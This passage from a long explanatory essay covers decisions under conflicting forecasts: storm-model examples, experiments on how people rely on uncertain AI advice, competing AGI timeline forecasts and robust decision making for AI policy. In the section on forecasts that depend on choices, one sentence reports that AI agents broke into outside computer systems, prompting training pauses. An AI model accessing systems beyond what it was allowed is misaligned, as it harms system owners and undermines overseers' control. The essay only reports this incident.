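and the standard deviation is about 5 strikes. If every town's chance depends on which model is right, the variance has two parts. Chance contributes 16 if model A is right (100 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 4.75 if model B is (100 × 0.05 × 0.95), an average of about 10.4. Doubt about the models contributes much more. The expected number of strikes is either 80 or 5, each 37.5 away from the mean, so the total variance is

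10.4 + 37.5² ≈ 1,417,

and the standard deviation is about 38.

Suppose all 100 towns prepare and share their losses through a common fund. The expected total is 1,875 in both cases. With independent chances, a fund of 2,200 would almost always be enough, but with shared doubt about the models it would run out about half the time, because losses would be around 3,000 if model A was right. Adding more towns shrinks the uncertainty in the share of towns struck towards zero when chances are independent, but with shared model error it never falls below 37.5 percentage points.

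Spreading the towns across different sources of error helps. If they are split into ten regions of ten towns, and which model is right in one region is independent of which is right in the others, the standard deviation falls to about 12 strikes. Buying forecasts from ten companies would therefore achieve little if all ten trained their models on the same data and made the same mistake.

An authority responsible for all 100 towns could also vary what they do:

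| Plan for the 100 towns | Expected loss if model A is right | Expected loss if model B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prepare | 3,000 | 750 | 1,875 |
| Half evacuate, half prepare | 2,500 | 1,375 | 1,937.5 |
| All evacuate | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Half evacuate, half do nothing | 5,000 | 1,250 | 3,125 |

Evacuating half the towns and preparing the rest adds only 62.5 to the average loss and reduces the loss by 500 if model A is right. An authority that couldn't withstand a loss of 3,000 might reasonably choose this plan. Mixing actions doesn't always help, though. Evacuating half the towns and leaving the rest unprotected is worse than preparing all of them, whichever model is right.

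If the storms arrive one after another, the towns can learn from earlier outcomes. After one strike, the next town should evacuate, and after one miss it should prepare, with the chance of a strike down to 18%. On average, seeing one earlier outcome lowers the next town's expected loss from 18.75 to about 15.1. If the strikes were independent and each were known to have a 42.5% chance, the earlier outcome would not help. An authority that doubts its models therefore has a reason to stagger its decisions if it can, provided that the towns that go first don't lose more from acting early than the others gain.

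## Experiments on how people use uncertain and conflicting forecasts

Whichever rule the town follows, its residents still have to act on the result, and whether they do may depend on how officials present the forecasts. Researchers have tested how people respond to vague forecasts, conflicting forecasts, and explanations of why an AI model is uncertain. Most of these experiments used short tasks with little money at stake.

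### How people tell chance from ignorance

Even young children seem to treat chance and ignorance differently. In an experiment by Robinson and others, children aged four to six placed trays under orange and green doors to predict whether an orange or a green block would come out of a bag. Before the draw, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had already taken out a block and hidden it, most chose a single door, although they knew no more about the block's colour than before.

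Fox and Ulkumen use this and other experiments to describe how people distinguish ignorance from chance. People associate ignorance with a single case, where a statement is either true or false and they are more or less confident which. They associate chance with how often something happens across a class of similar cases. They also tend to say "I'm 90% sure" when they mean ignorance and "there's a 90% chance" when they mean chance.

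The distinction can affect the numbers people give. Someone confident that France is slightly larger than Spain should be 100% sure that it is larger, but someone confident that Norway's football team is slightly stronger than Sweden's might give Norway only a 60% chance of beating Sweden. In one experiment that Fox and Ulkumen cite, people claimed complete certainty more than 15 times as often about general knowledge as about upcoming basketball games. A resident who asks which of models A and B is right may therefore become too sure of one, while a resident who asks how often such storms strike may settle on a number between the two forecasts.

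People are also less willing to bet when something draws attention to their ignorance. They would rather guess the roll of a die before the throw than after it. In another experiment, people became more reluctant to bet on an unfamiliar share price when they learned that financial analysts were making the same choice, which reminded them of what they didn't know. These results suggest that people might rely less on an AI model if told that its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge than if told that it comes from chance.

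### Labelling an AI's uncertainty

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested this with house prices. 80 US residents, recruited online, each estimated the prices of 12 houses from four facts, such as the living space and the number of bedrooms. After each estimate, participants saw a price range from a simulated AI and could revise their answer. The width of the ranges varied from 3% to 90% either side of the AI's estimate. Half of the participants were told that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other half "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Everyone had to pass a test on what their label meant.

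The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If someone first guesses $300,000, the AI's estimate is $400,000 and the person then moves to $340,000, the weight is 40,000/100,000 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The researchers used the middle of the range as the AI's estimate. They left out weights below 0 or above 1.2, so the results exclude answers that moved away from the advice.

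Their statistical model implies roughly these average weights, if 90% uncertainty counts as 0.9 in it:

| First estimate | Label | Weight at 10% uncertainty | Weight at 90% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI's range | Data | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Outside the AI's range | Knowledge | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Inside the AI's range | Data | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Inside the AI's range | Knowledge | 0.29 | 0.24 |

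When their first estimate was outside the range, people relied less on advice the more uncertain it was, whatever the label. Reliance seemed to fall faster with the knowledge label, in line with Fox and Ulkumen's account, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With only 40 people per label, the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to reliance falling twice as fast with the knowledge label. Holstein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people respond differently to the two labels when each person sees only one, which is more than this test supports.

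In a second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 apartments. Everyone saw the AI's overall range, and one group also saw separate ratings of data and knowledge uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". People gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.45 with the separate ratings and 0.48 without them, not a significant difference. Raising a rating from "very low" to "very high" lowered the weight by similar amounts, about 0.27 for data uncertainty and 0.24 for knowledge uncertainty. When both ratings were very high, the median weight was zero. An exploratory analysis suggested that people rejected highly uncertain advice more often when they saw the separate ratings.

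Holstein and colleagues did not test whether any of this improved decisions, and the weight of advice can't show whether it did. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, someone guesses $250,000 and the AI estimates $400,000. Moving a third of the way towards the AI's estimate gives the right price, but adopting that estimate doubles the error.

In the first experiment, participants had nothing to gain from the label. The researchers set the middle of each range off from the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty, so an estimate with 40% uncertainty was 30% off under either label. In decision theory, the source of uncertainty matters mainly because it helps people decide whether to look for more information, but participants had no way to do so. A more useful experiment would let them pay for a second valuation, which might be worth buying if the AI had seen few similar houses,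 but less so if the prices of such houses vary a lot. So far, there is no evidence that naming the source of uncertainty improves decisions, and only weak evidence that it changes reliance.

### Wide ranges and first guesses

In the first house-price experiment, people moved much less towards the middle of the AI's range if their first estimate already fell inside it. This was the most important factor. Moving less seems reasonable when the range is narrow, since there is little left to correct, but a wide range will contain many estimates, including bad ones.

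Suppose someone guesses $300,000 and the AI's estimate is $400,000. With 10% uncertainty, the range is $360,000 to $440,000, and the guess is outside it. With 40% uncertainty, the range is $240,000 to $560,000, and the guess is inside it. The person may feel that the AI has confirmed the guess, although the estimate is the same and only the uncertainty has grown. Similarly, a resident who already expects the storm to miss could take a forecast of "between 5% and 80%" as support.

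Experiments suggest that officials can admit uncertainty in a forecast without making people ignore it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 experiments with 17,615 participants, who earned bonuses for accurate predictions about sports, Covid-19 deaths or other people's preferences. All participants saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser, and some also saw a confidence interval. For example, a football forecast might give a best guess of 45 total points and a 75% chance that the total will be between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 experiments, people were more likely to follow the advice when it came with an interval, though not always by a significant margin.

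This is consistent with the house-price results, because Holstein and colleagues compared wide ranges with narrow ones and did not test an estimate without a range. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may not believe an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen. They also suggest that an interval may persuade people to give up a guess that lies outside it. In the house-price experiment, people whose own guesses lay outside the range relied most on the AI.

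### Conflict compared with vagueness

Models A and B give precise forecasts that conflict. Psychologists have compared this situation with one in which forecasters agree but are vague. They showed 130 students in New York three pairs of expert forecasts of how much the sea would rise at Californian ports over 50 years. Each pair covered the same span, from 10 to 40 inches:

| Pair of forecasts | One expert | Other expert | Width of students' own range | Confidence, out of 7 |
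|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise but conflicting | 10 inches | 40 inches | 21.7 inches | 3.78 |
| Vague but agreeing | 10–40 inches | 10–40 inches | 23.3 inches | 4.28 |
| Vague and conflicting | 10–25 inches | 25–40 inches | 20.1 inches | 3.98 |

The students' average best guess was about 25 inches for every pair of experts, but they were most confident when the experts gave vague forecasts that agreed, and least confident when the experts gave precise forecasts that conflicted. They also rated the vague, agreeing pair as the most credible. This is partly reasonable, since two experts who predict exactly 10 and exactly 40 inches can't both be right, while two who both predict 10 to 40 inches can.

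The students' ranges are harder to defend. They were narrowest when the experts' ranges met at 25 inches, perhaps because that number stood out. The experts agreed on almost nothing else, yet the students left out about a third of the experts' combined span.

A larger online experiment with 937 participants gave similar results, but the effect on confidence was much smaller. Confidence was 4.39 for the vague, agreeing pair and 4.23 for the precise, conflicting pair. Participants could also buy insurance against losing a bet on their estimate, and they bought about as much in both cases. Disagreement therefore seems to lower trust more than stated vagueness does, but the effect may be too small to change what people do.

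This experiment also included 30 pairs of ranges with different amounts of overlap. People rated overlapping ranges much as they rated forecasts that agreed, and ranges that only touched or left a gap much as they rated forecasts that conflicted. Forecasters who state their ranges too narrowly could therefore appear to disagree more than their evidence justifies.

The researchers told some students that both experts had used the same model and others that the experts had used different ones, but this had no significant effect on the students' answers. Whether the experts used the same model should matter, because two forecasts from one model share its faults.

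How professionals react to conflicting forecasts may depend on the type of risk. Cabantous and colleagues (2011) gave American insurers risk estimates from two modelling firms. For catastrophic risks such as floods, the insurers tended to charge more when the firms disagreed than when both gave the same vague range. For house fires, they tended to do the opposite.

None of this shows which reaction leads to more accurate forecasts. The students' bets would have taken 50 years to settle, so the researchers generated the "true" sea level from the experts' own ranges.

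### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied conflicting advice on questions with known answers. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. In the main experiment, 260 of them gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer.

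Each AI adviser was a simple model that was right about exactly 35 of the 50 cases. The researchers drew the advisers from a set of equally accurate models, like those in the audits described earlier, so the advisers often disagreed.

People's first answers were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, final accuracy averaged 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% with one AI to 68% with three. The number of AIs made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

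Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect. The table shows how often people with five advisers switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it:

| Task | All five AIs agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this partly to pressure to conform, though participants rated the pressure they felt at only 1.1 to 1.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. People could also have good reasons to follow a larger majority. If each AI is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent and both answers start out equally likely, a unanimous panel of five is right about 99% of the time. A four-to-one majority is right 93% of the time, and a three-to-two majority only 70%, the same as a single AI.

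As in the Catalan prison audit, agreement among similar models was weaker evidence than it looked, because all the AIs learned from the same 500 examples and their errors were probably far from independent. In the income task, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel usually adopted its answer, but their final answers were right only 56% of the time on average. When they had been right and all five AIs were wrong, they kept the correct answer only 20% of the time.

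When the panel split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly in any task. The researchers attribute this to confusion, and people did become less confident in the income and reoffending tasks. But the AIs probably split on the hardest cases, where even someone who weighed the advice perfectly might have gained little. Because the researchers didn't assign agreement and disagreement at random, the effect of a dissenting AI can't be separated from the difficulty of the case in these results. The researchers could separate them by showing different people the same case with or without the dissenting advice.

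The remaining 88 participants saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. This made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

### Who issues the forecast

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. Matching warnings from both sources increased their trust and their intention to protect themselves. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

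In the town, this would mean acting on model A's 80%, as the cautious rule in decision theory also recommends. How many extra false alarms this habit causes depends on how often the forecasts conflict. In the invented record of 100 nights, a town that acted whenever either model gave 80% would have acted on 22 nights and been ready for 17 storms. A town that followed model A alone would have acted on 20 nights and been ready for 16. If the models conflicted more often, there could be many more false alarms, and people might stop responding to them. Experiments in which people say what they would do in a described disaster can't show whether that would happen.

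People sometimes trust AI at least as much as humans. *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* treats reliance on a financial forecast as a bet with unknown odds. In a laboratory experiment with real payments, participants were more optimistic about the accuracy of machine-learning analysts than of human ones, and this optimism predicted greater trust in the machines. Their attitude to unknown odds was similar for human and machine analysts. They generally sought such odds, whereas most people avoid them in Ellsberg's urn experiment.

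Participants also underreacted to differences in how likely forecasts were to be accurate. For example, someone who believed that one analyst had a 30% chance of being right and another had a 70% chance might treat the chances almost as if they were 45% and 55%. The people who did this most were the least likely to act on their beliefs about accuracy. The tendency was stronger among participants who knew more about finance, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these participants saw more ambiguity in the forecasts. Publishing a model's track record might therefore change what people believe about the model more than how much they rely on it.

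### What low-stakes tasks leave out

In the first house-price experiment, participants earned $2, and the most accurate tenth received another $1.30, so trusting a wrong estimate could lose them only the bonus. An official responding to a storm forecast faces more serious consequences. One who ignores a correct warning could be responsible for deaths, and one who orders a needless evacuation will have to explain it.

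Even imagined stakes may affect how much people rely on AI. Tsuchiya and Baba reminded participants that predictions of reoffending have serious consequences in real life, and one participant wrote that they couldn't let the AI take responsibility. With a single AI adviser, people who first disagreed with it switched to its answer 33% of the time in the reoffending task, compared with 54% in the income task. Being less willing to switch also meant they corrected fewer mistakes. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves 36% of the time in the reoffending task, compared with 59% in the income task. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the stakes may not be the reason for these differences.

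The participants also had little experience with the models they were judging. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, work with the same models for whole seasons. Residents of a coastal town remember earlier warnings and talk to their neighbours before deciding whether to leave. A weather agency could learn more about such decisions by randomly varying the wording of its warnings between similar districts, while keeping the recommended action the same, and counting how many people evacuate.

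## Surveys and scenario studies of the future of AI

Governments deciding how to regulate AI also have to choose between conflicting forecasts, though most of these are made by people rather than AI models. Some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers within about a year, while others expect nothing comparable for decades. Nobody can check either forecast against past cases, because AI has never reached that point. What governments and companies do in the meantime may also change the outcome.

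### A fast forecast and a slow one

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the shortest timelines for AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the group's August dates for an "automated coder", and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives its November forecast of a more advanced system. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters expects much slower progress. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports the panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its median date for reaching it.

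| | AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Expert panel, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Automated coder: a leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers without AI | AGI: AI outperforms top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost |
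| Date | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, one per author | Probably 2027 | Median of 2050 |
| Condition | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | No substantial deliberate slowdown | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The panel's forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. This condition comes from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gives it a median chance of 80%. Multiplying that by the panel's 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives an overall chance of roughly 40%.

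Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also disagree with each other. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Eli Lifland's range for the same event was June 2027 to October 2070.

The group's simplest method starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches 20, the level Kokotajlo associates with an automated coder:

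months remaining = doubling time × log₂(19 / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift in August was 2 and that the doubling time was five months. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The other rows below put different inputs into the same formula:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
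| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |

Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The present uplift is therefore in dispute, and the choice of value moves the date by more than a year.

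The group's full forecasts also use revenue and the length of task that AI can complete. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But all three extrapolate the same few years of rapid progress and would be wrong if it stalled, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Someone who doubts a model can still change an input and see how the forecast changes. The panel's estimate of 2050 is the median of many people's judgements, so it has no comparable inputs to adjust.

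### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Kokotajlo's August date and the panel's date are more than 22 years apart, but they are for different events. Coding is one occupation, and AI could master it long before it mastered most office work.

Small differences in a question can also move people's answers by decades. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

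These answers look inconsistent, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), explains a similar gap in an earlier round by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But according to Portfolio, the survey asked when occupations *could* be automated, and its authors don't know why the gap is so large.

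Deployment matters when a forecast is about effects on the economy. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it would then take less than ten more years for AI to be actually doing even half of them. An AI company could see this as a forecast of fast progress, while a labour ministry could see it as a forecast of slow change.

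Differences in definition explain much less of the gap after November. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That definition is at least as demanding as the panel's definition of AGI, yet their forecast is still about two decades earlier than the panel's.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the condition that nobody slows down. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 40% chance that governments impose a pause that would prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50% = 30%. The possibility of a pause could delay the median by years, but only a very long pause would push it to 2050. The panel also answered in the spring, before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and its members might answer differently now.

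The remaining disagreement seems to be real. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing.

### What nearer evidence can test

Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: whether AI companies can reach AGI by scaling up present methods, how quickly AI will improve once it does much of its own research, and how quickly it will spread through the economy. Evidence available before AGI bears on all three, though it bears on some better than others.

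Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, can show whether AI is still improving but not how close it is to AGI. AI also often becomes too good at a benchmark for it to measure further progress. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, scores rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, close to the level of human experts. Part of such a rise may come from training on the test questions. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on MMLU 57% of the time.

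Task length is a harder measure for AI to outgrow. METR measures how long tasks take a human professional and finds the length at which AI succeeds half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster more recently. A slowdown would be evidence against the fast forecasts, but nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo cut the length he required, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With his doubling time of four months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3), though no measurement had shown that either threshold was right.

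Evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is the most relevant to forecasts of fast AI progress and the hardest to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on 5 November. Their main estimate is that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

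This surprised the AI Futures Project, which calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even its most aggressive model, less than three months old, had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched 1.7, and their median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The model had given these futures little weight, so they may match November's figure for the wrong reasons if the model left out something important. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the group acknowledges that its quick analysis may contain errors.

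Outsiders can't check the report's most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted material could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". A sceptic objected that the report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR also called for far more concrete evidence. The lower end of METR's range, 1.3, would have been much less surprising than 2.

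Some earlier AI forecasts can now be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Most of the forecasts were too slow, which counts somewhat against the panel's 2050 forecast for AGI, because the panel consists of experts and superforecasters. However, the forecasts all cover the same 18 months, so most of them may have been too slow for a single reason, such as unusually fast progress in that period. Forecasters who are right about next year's benchmarks could also be wrong about AGI.

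A forecast can't be tested if its key terms aren't defined. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report scores its predictions each year, and counted two of last year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But in a year's time, people will be able to argue for almost any score on the AGI prediction.

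Evidence on AI's economic effects may remain ambiguous the longest. Sarma and colleagues note that we would expect weak productivity figures both if AI spreads slowly and if companies are still making the investments that come before a boom. Even people who agree about AI's abilities may disagree about its effects. *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey by Ezra Karger and others in which most groups, including economists and superforecasters, expected economic growth of no more than 4% a year even if AI progress was rapid.

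### Forecasts that depend on choices

The date of AGI, unlike a storm's path, depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet. In 2026, OpenAI held back training several times after its AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. AP reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. In October, OpenAI announced that it would no longer train its models on the live internet, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

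Trends in computing power could not have predicted these decisions. A two-week delay makes little difference to a forecast for 2027 and even less to one for 2050, but the cause of the pauses matters more. If more capable systems cause more serious incidents, fast progress makes a long pause more likely, and extending the trend would miss this.

The AI Futures Project is trying to bring about a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Kommersant's *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ* describes the group's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which countries agree to such a pause and open their research to international inspection. The group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody slows down, so it is consistent with campaigning for a slowdown.

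The forecast could also influence the date of the event. Governments that believe it may impose a pause, which would delay the event, while companies that believe it may spend more to get there first. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chipmakers came to use it as a schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

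A pause in AI development would make the fast forecast harder to score. If governments impose a two-year pause in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the outcome won't show whether one would have appeared without the pause. Forecasters could also use a minor pause to excuse a bad forecast, unless they state in advance how long a pause must last, and how many companies it must affect, to count as a substantial slowdown.

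Some forecasts take policy choices into account. In a study by MIT researchers, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts put 18 of the risks above 10%, but only five when they assumed cost-effective precautions. These estimates are more useful to a government than a single probability of catastrophe but, as with other conditional forecasts, nobody can fully check them.

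### Robust decision making

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but strong evidence may arrive too late to protect people. The report needed two updates within a year because AI was advancing too fast for its annual schedule.

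Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under complexity and deep uncertainty, advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He favours using several models, learning over time, and involving the people affected in finding robust options. In robust decision making, the method he and others developed at RAND, people usually proceed like this:

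1. They agree what they want to achieve or avoid, and list the available options.
2. Analysts use computer models to run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures, varying the uncertain inputs together.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each option fails.
4. They revise the options to deal with those failures and run them again.
5. They choose signs to watch for, called triggers, that would lead them to change course.

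In robust decision making, analysts don't need to agree first on how likely each future is. Minimising regret also avoids probabilities, but it is a way to choose from a fixed list of options. In robust decision making, people use the ways options fail to design better ones.

The losses in the table below are invented for illustration, and lower is better. A government is considering limits on the training of powerful AI models and will accept a loss of up to 40.

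| Policy | Fast progress, a year's warning | Fast progress, a month's warning | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits now | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Wait | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Evaluate first | 30 | 80 | 8 |
| Standby limits | 32 | 38 | 15 |

Suppose the government starts by considering only the first three policies. "Limits now" fails if progress is slow, because it holds back useful work for years, and "wait" fails if progress is fast. Under "evaluate first", the government pays independent experts to test AI models and asks the legislature for limits if the results are alarming. This works with a year's warning but not with a month's, because passing a law takes too long.

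The government therefore adds "standby limits", which the legislature passes in advance and which take effect only if the experts find a specified danger. If progress is slow, this costs more than "evaluate first", because companies have to prepare for limits that may never apply. It is the only policy that is acceptable in all three futures, though it isn't the best in any of them.

### RAND's advice on triggers

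Sarma and colleagues apply this kind of thinking to AGI in a review of forecasting methods. AI models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. They conclude that the general shift towards earlier dates is meaningful but that forecasts of specific years deserve little confidence, and they advise governments to prepare for a range of futures.

They recommend some measures whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems and tracking what AI can do. Other measures should depend on evidence suited to their purpose. Security measures should depend on what a model can do in tests before its release, because a model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone can buy it. Help for displaced workers can respond to job losses and wages, although governments need to set up the programmes beforehand.

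They suggest that people should reconsider the slower forecasts if AI completes several-week software projects without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating such signs as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single achievement of this kind changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people will dispute what each one means when AI reaches it.

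This is a weakness in "standby limits", which depend on that kind of threshold. If people have to reinterpret each trigger when AI reaches it, a government with a month's warning may spend that month arguing about what the trigger means. An automatic response avoids the delay but may be wrong for the circumstances. One compromise is a short automatic pause while officials decide whether to extend it.

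### Whether the approach works

The analysts' choice of futures can determine which policy looks robust. If they had left out the future with fast progress and a month's warning, "evaluate first" would have been acceptable and cheaper than "standby limits" in both remaining futures.

Published scenarios involve similar choices. CFG's *The future of AI* offers five, which differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience to AI accidents is a good hedge across four futures. He assumes that advanced AI brings large benefits in all four and varies only the harm, so his argument doesn't show how much resilience would be worth if the benefits were small.

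Defenders can reply that a model with thousands of futures is less likely to miss an important one than a handful of stories is, and that critics can add their own. This helps when the missing future is a different combination of inputs already in the model, but not when it depends on an input the analysts haven't thought of.

Robust options also have drawbacks. If progress is slow, "standby limits" lose 15 and waiting loses nothing. Sarma and colleagues list harms of premature rules, such as compliance work that favours large companies over new ones and research that never happens. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people didn't make.

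Triggers may also come too late. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, but its report appeared in November 2026. Cotra said that, from her reading of it, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If a superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, the public may have learned of the acceleration only months beforehand. Sarma and colleagues recommend more frequent monitoring, which would help, but outsiders would still depend on the companies for access. A lower trigger would give earlier warning but also cause more false alarms.

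Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove them from the decision. Suppose the two kinds of fast progress in the table are equally likely. A government that wanted the lowest expected loss would then choose as follows:

| Chance of fast progress | Policy with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below 24% | Wait |
| 24–26% | Evaluate first |
| 26–67% | Standby limits |
| Above 67% | Limits now |

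A government that chooses "standby limits" without discussing probabilities is acting as if the chance of fast progress were between 26% and 67%. The result also depends on setting the largest acceptable loss at 40. At 35, no policy would pass, and at 45, "limits now" would pass too. Someone who objected to the result would find it easier to argue with a stated probability than with a limit of 40.

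Supporters of robust decision making could accept this and add the probabilities at the end. The table then shows that people don't need to agree on a probability, because someone who puts it at 30% and someone who puts it at 60% would choose the same policy. Averaging their forecasts would lead to the same choice but would hide how far forecasts can differ before the choice changes.

### Acting mainly on one forecast

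Sometimes it makes sense to act mainly on one forecast. According to the table, a government that is 90% confident of fast progress should impose limits now, and one that is 90% confident of slow progress should wait. Preparing for every future also divides money and attention, and programmes that take five years to set up will be useless if the fast forecast is right.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for planning for difficult cases, whatever one thinks of AI's prospects. They point out that American leaders foresaw many of the trends behind past crises but failed to plan for the most challenging forms those crises could take. *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that a plan is bad if it assumes nothing decisive will happen in 2027 or if it has no fallback in case progress takes longer.

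How bad the outcomes would be may matter more than when they would happen. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts before 2028. That falls within the range for "standby limits", yet the group wants companies to pause or substantially slow development now. It presumably expects much greater harm from fast progress than the losses shown in the table. If every loss under fast progress were ten times larger, "limits now" would have the lowest expected loss once the chance of fast progress passed about 17%. A government that gave fast progress only a 20% chance would then choose the same policy as one that gave it 90%.
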